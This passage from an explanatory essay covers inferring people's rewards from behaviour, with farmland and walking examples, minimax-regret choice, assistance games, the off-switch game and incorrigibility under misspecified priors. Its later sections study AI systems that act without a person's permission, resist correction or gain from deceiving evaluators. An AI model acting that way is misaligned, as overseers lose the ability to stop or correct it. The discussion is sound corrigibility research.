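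Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show how large such errors can be with a simulated firm that enters and leaves a market. Economists can't infer the firm's entry cost, its fixed cost of operating or the scrap value it recovers on leaving from its behaviour, so they usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Either choice fits the behaviour perfectly. Without a subsidy, the firm enters 73.0 percent of the time when demand is low.

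| | True costs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entering with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

Under the true costs the two subsidies are the same, since 10 percent of 9 is 0.9. The first wrong model turns the percentage subsidy into a small tax, and the second turns it into a payment of more than 11.

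The same thing happened with real data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set the cost of switching land out of crops to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues fitted one model with that assumption and another that used the resale price of land to measure V, the total value of being in a given state. Knowing V removes the freedom that comes from potentials, which let them reject the zero assumption.

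Both versions predicted that a lasting 10 percent rise in crop returns would expand cropland by about 5.7 percent. For a tax on fertiliser, the first version predicted a 32 percent increase in cropland and the second a 16 percent decrease. The researchers modelled the tax as a charge equal to a tenth of the benefit of resting the land for a year. In the first version, resting the land appeared to make replanting much more expensive, so the benefit was negative and the tax became a subsidy.

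The resale prices help only if they match what the land is worth to its owner, which is itself an assumption. Most things people value, such as being in the park, have no such price because nobody buys and sells them.

Whatever the transition probabilities, the analyst can safely add a known amount to any reward, multiply all the rewards by one factor, or remove an option without altering where the others lead. Changing some rewards by a percentage is generally unsafe, and so is changing where actions lead. A correct formula for the reward can make more predictions safe. In the farmland model, the data determine how strongly owners respond to crop returns, so the analyst can predict the effect of more volatile returns without knowing the switching costs.

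Predicting behaviour is also easier than judging whether someone is better off. Suppose a treatment doubled the intensity of everything Ruth feels. We would predict the same new frequency of walks from either reward. But the treatment would raise her prospects once in the park from 6 to 12 under her own reward, and leave them at 0 under Omar's.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the data determine a single answer for only a narrow set of counterfactuals, and they study what can still be learned about the others. Often an analyst can report a range. If we fix the reward for staying at 1, every reward that fits Ruth's log assigns some number w to walking and 3 − w to the park. If w lies between 0 and 3, she will walk the rerouted path between 27 and 88 percent of the time, which is too wide a range for a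 machine to decide whether to take her for a walk.

### Limiting the worst loss

Lazzati and Metelli propose a rule for choosing when several rewards remain possible. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward. One constraint might be that a person's policy is optimal, and a second that she prefers one trip to another. The rewards that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set. An application consists of the analyst's available choices and the loss from each choice under each possible reward.

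Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the x that minimises

(largest loss from x under any reward in the feasible set)

The loss that remains is called the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. It can be zero for one use of a log and large for another.

On the old path, Ruth has zero regret if she walks at once, because that is the best plan under both rewards. On the rerouted path, staying at home for ever is worth 2 under both rewards, while always walking is worth 0 under her own reward and 6 under Omar's. The table shows the regret of each plan.

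| Plan on the rerouted path | Regret if Ruth's own reward is right | Regret if Omar's is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 4 |
| Always walk | 2 | 0 |
| Commit at the outset to always walk with probability 2/3, and otherwise to always stay | 4/3 | 4/3 |

If the machine commits to walking with probability p, its expected regret is 2p in the first case and 4(1 − p) in the second. These are equal at p = 2/3, and any other p makes one of them larger. The rule reduces the worst expected regret to 4/3, compared with 2 for always walking and 4 for always staying. Alternating between walking and staying each period, starting with a walk, also gives a regret of 4/3 in both cases, without randomisation.

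But Ruth does want to stay at home. Two times out of three, the rule commits her to walking in circles, whereas a machine that guessed she preferred to stay would have lost nothing. The rule protects her against a large loss but gives the machine no new information about what she wants.

It also depends heavily on which rewards the analyst lists. If w could be as high as 5, the machine should commit to walking with probability 4/5, and the worst expected regret rises to 1.6. Ruth's behaviour on the old path is no evidence for a limit of 3 over 5. If w has no limit in either direction, the worst expected regret is unlimited for every plan. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and 1, which is an assumption about the person.

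The experiment estimated how much more a simulated person valued one way of driving than another. She cared about three kinds of object on a three-lane road, and the true difference in value between always steering right and always steering left was 0.39. The algorithm had six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single trips. Under the rewards consistent with all six, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02.

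The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an answer wrong by 1.64. The actual error was 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which way of driving she preferred, and the midpoint had the right sign partly by luck. The calculation is useful mainly for the bound of 0.82, which is large enough that the analyst should collect more feedback before relying on the estimate.

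### What a question is worth

The machine could ask Ruth whether she would still like to walk now that the path leads straight home. If she answers accurately, it can choose the right plan and its regret is zero. In the worst case, the question reduces expected regret by 4/3, so it is worth asking if her time and annoyance amount to less than that. Asking whether she would like to walk on the old path would not help, because she would give the same answer under both rewards.

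An analyst who assigns probabilities to the two rewards can calculate the expected value of asking the question. If each reward has a probability of one half, the expected regret is 1 for always walking and 2 for always staying. The machine should therefore walk, and an accurate answer is worth 1 because it would remove that regret. If Ruth's own reward has a probability of 90 percent, the machine should keep her at home, and an accurate answer is worth only 0.4.

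People don't always answer accurately. Suppose the machine instead assigns equal probabilities to the two rewards and watches Ruth make one softmax choice on the rerouted path. She walks 27 percent of the time under her own reward and 88 percent under Omar's. If the machine then always does what she did, its expected regret falls from 1 to about 0.51. Even a million observations of the old path would not reduce it.

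### Machines that remain uncertain

Assistance games build this kind of questioning into the machine's objective. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this removes an incentive to deceive, because the machine's success depends on the true reward rather than on human feedback. A robot hand that only appeared to hold a ball would gain nothing from the evaluators' approval. The approach is difficult in practice because planning under uncertainty about the reward is generally intractable, and because the machine needs a model that predicts how people respond to its actions. *AssistanceZero* tackles both problems in a Minecraft building task with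 more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

The clearest result about deferring to people comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Let U be the value of the act to the person, with 0 for switching off. A rational person allows the act only when U is at least 0. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is the smaller of

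(probability that U > 0) × (average U when positive)

(probability that U < 0) × (average size of U when negative)

This is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that either sign is possible.

In Ruth's case, the machine might propose to keep her walking on the rerouted path, where U is −2 under her own reward and 4 under Omar's. If the two rewards are equally probable, walking at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 2, because Ruth stops the walk if it would be bad for her, so an accurate answer to the question is worth the difference of 1.

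The case for waiting is weaker when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose Ruth makes softmax errors with σ = 1 when she decides whether to stop the walk. If the machine is 99 percent sure of Omar's reward, acting at once is worth 3.94 and waiting is worth 3.89, so it will act without her permission. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the person has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

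These models assume that the person and the machine both know the prior, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers unlikely in practice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same assumption, and in its model the machine's update after an action depends on the person's whole policy, not only the action. To learn from Ruth stopping the walk, the machine has to know when else she would have stopped it. The forward model therefore matters as much as before, even though the machine is now uncertain about the reward.

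### When the prior excludes the truth

Suppose the designers are convinced that everyone enjoys walking, so the machine considers only values of w between 2 and 3. Walking is the best choice on the rerouted path for all of these values. The machine is still uncertain how much Ruth enjoys walking, but this gives it no reason to wait, because under every reward it considers, she could only stop it by mistake. Her true w is 0, but the machine cannot learn this however often she refuses to walk. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward by how well that reward predicts the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

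*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects to assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), by analysing a machine whose representation of the reward has the wrong sign. Such a machine can fail each of the standard requirements for accepting correction, even after typical patches. Other errors in the model could cause similar failures, and fixing only some of them leaves the machine vulnerable to the rest.

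One reply is to use a broader prior. Suppose the machine gives Ruth's own reward a probability of 1 percent and Omar's 99 percent. Each time she stays at home on the rerouted path, the odds in favour of her own reward rise by a factor of about 6, and after three such days in a row its probability is 70 percent. A small initial probability is enough if the two rewards predict different behaviour and the machine keeps observing her before it takes control.

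Another reply is to have the machine check whether its model predicts what people do, and stop if it doesn't. With w between 2 and 3, the machine's model predicts that Ruth will walk the rerouted path at least 73 percent of the time. She walks it 27 percent of the time, so the check would soon expose the error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* accepts that such a check would prevent a bad plan, but only if the rest of the machine's model is sound. The check must also cover the right circumstances. It would miss the error on the old path, where all the machine's candidates correctly predict that she will walk 55 percent of the time.

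Neither reply helps when explanations predict the same answer to every possible question, as the two accounts of Tom's present bias do. However many questions the machine asks him, the relative probabilities of the two accounts stay where the designers set them.

Spizzirri raises a more basic objection, that these machines are uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent what the person values. Designers could broaden the prior to include other possibilities, such as a person with a preferential gap between two options, but they would still have to think of each possibility beforehand.

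### What each approach must assume

All three approaches need a forward model, and they add different assumptions to it.

| Approach | What it must assume | Result for Ruth on the rerouted path |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the decision depends on what is unidentified | The planner, discount factor and beliefs are right, and the change doesn't alter her tastes | Shows that the log can't settle the decision |
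| Limit the worst loss | The same, and the true reward is among the candidates, whose size has limits | Expected regret of at most 4/3 |
| Keep probabilities and ask or defer | A prior that includes the true reward and planner, a good enough model of how she responds, and a chance to ask before acting | No regret if she answers accurately |

The check needs the fewest assumptions, so it makes sense to do it first. On the old path, it shows that the machine can take Ruth to the park without asking her anything. When the candidates disagree, asking a question about the disagreement will usually help more than choosing between them more carefully. A worst-case rule is most useful when nobody can ask in time, for example when doctors must treat an unconscious patient whose wishes they don't know. Who drew up the list of possible wishes then matters a great deal, because the patient can't add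 to it.
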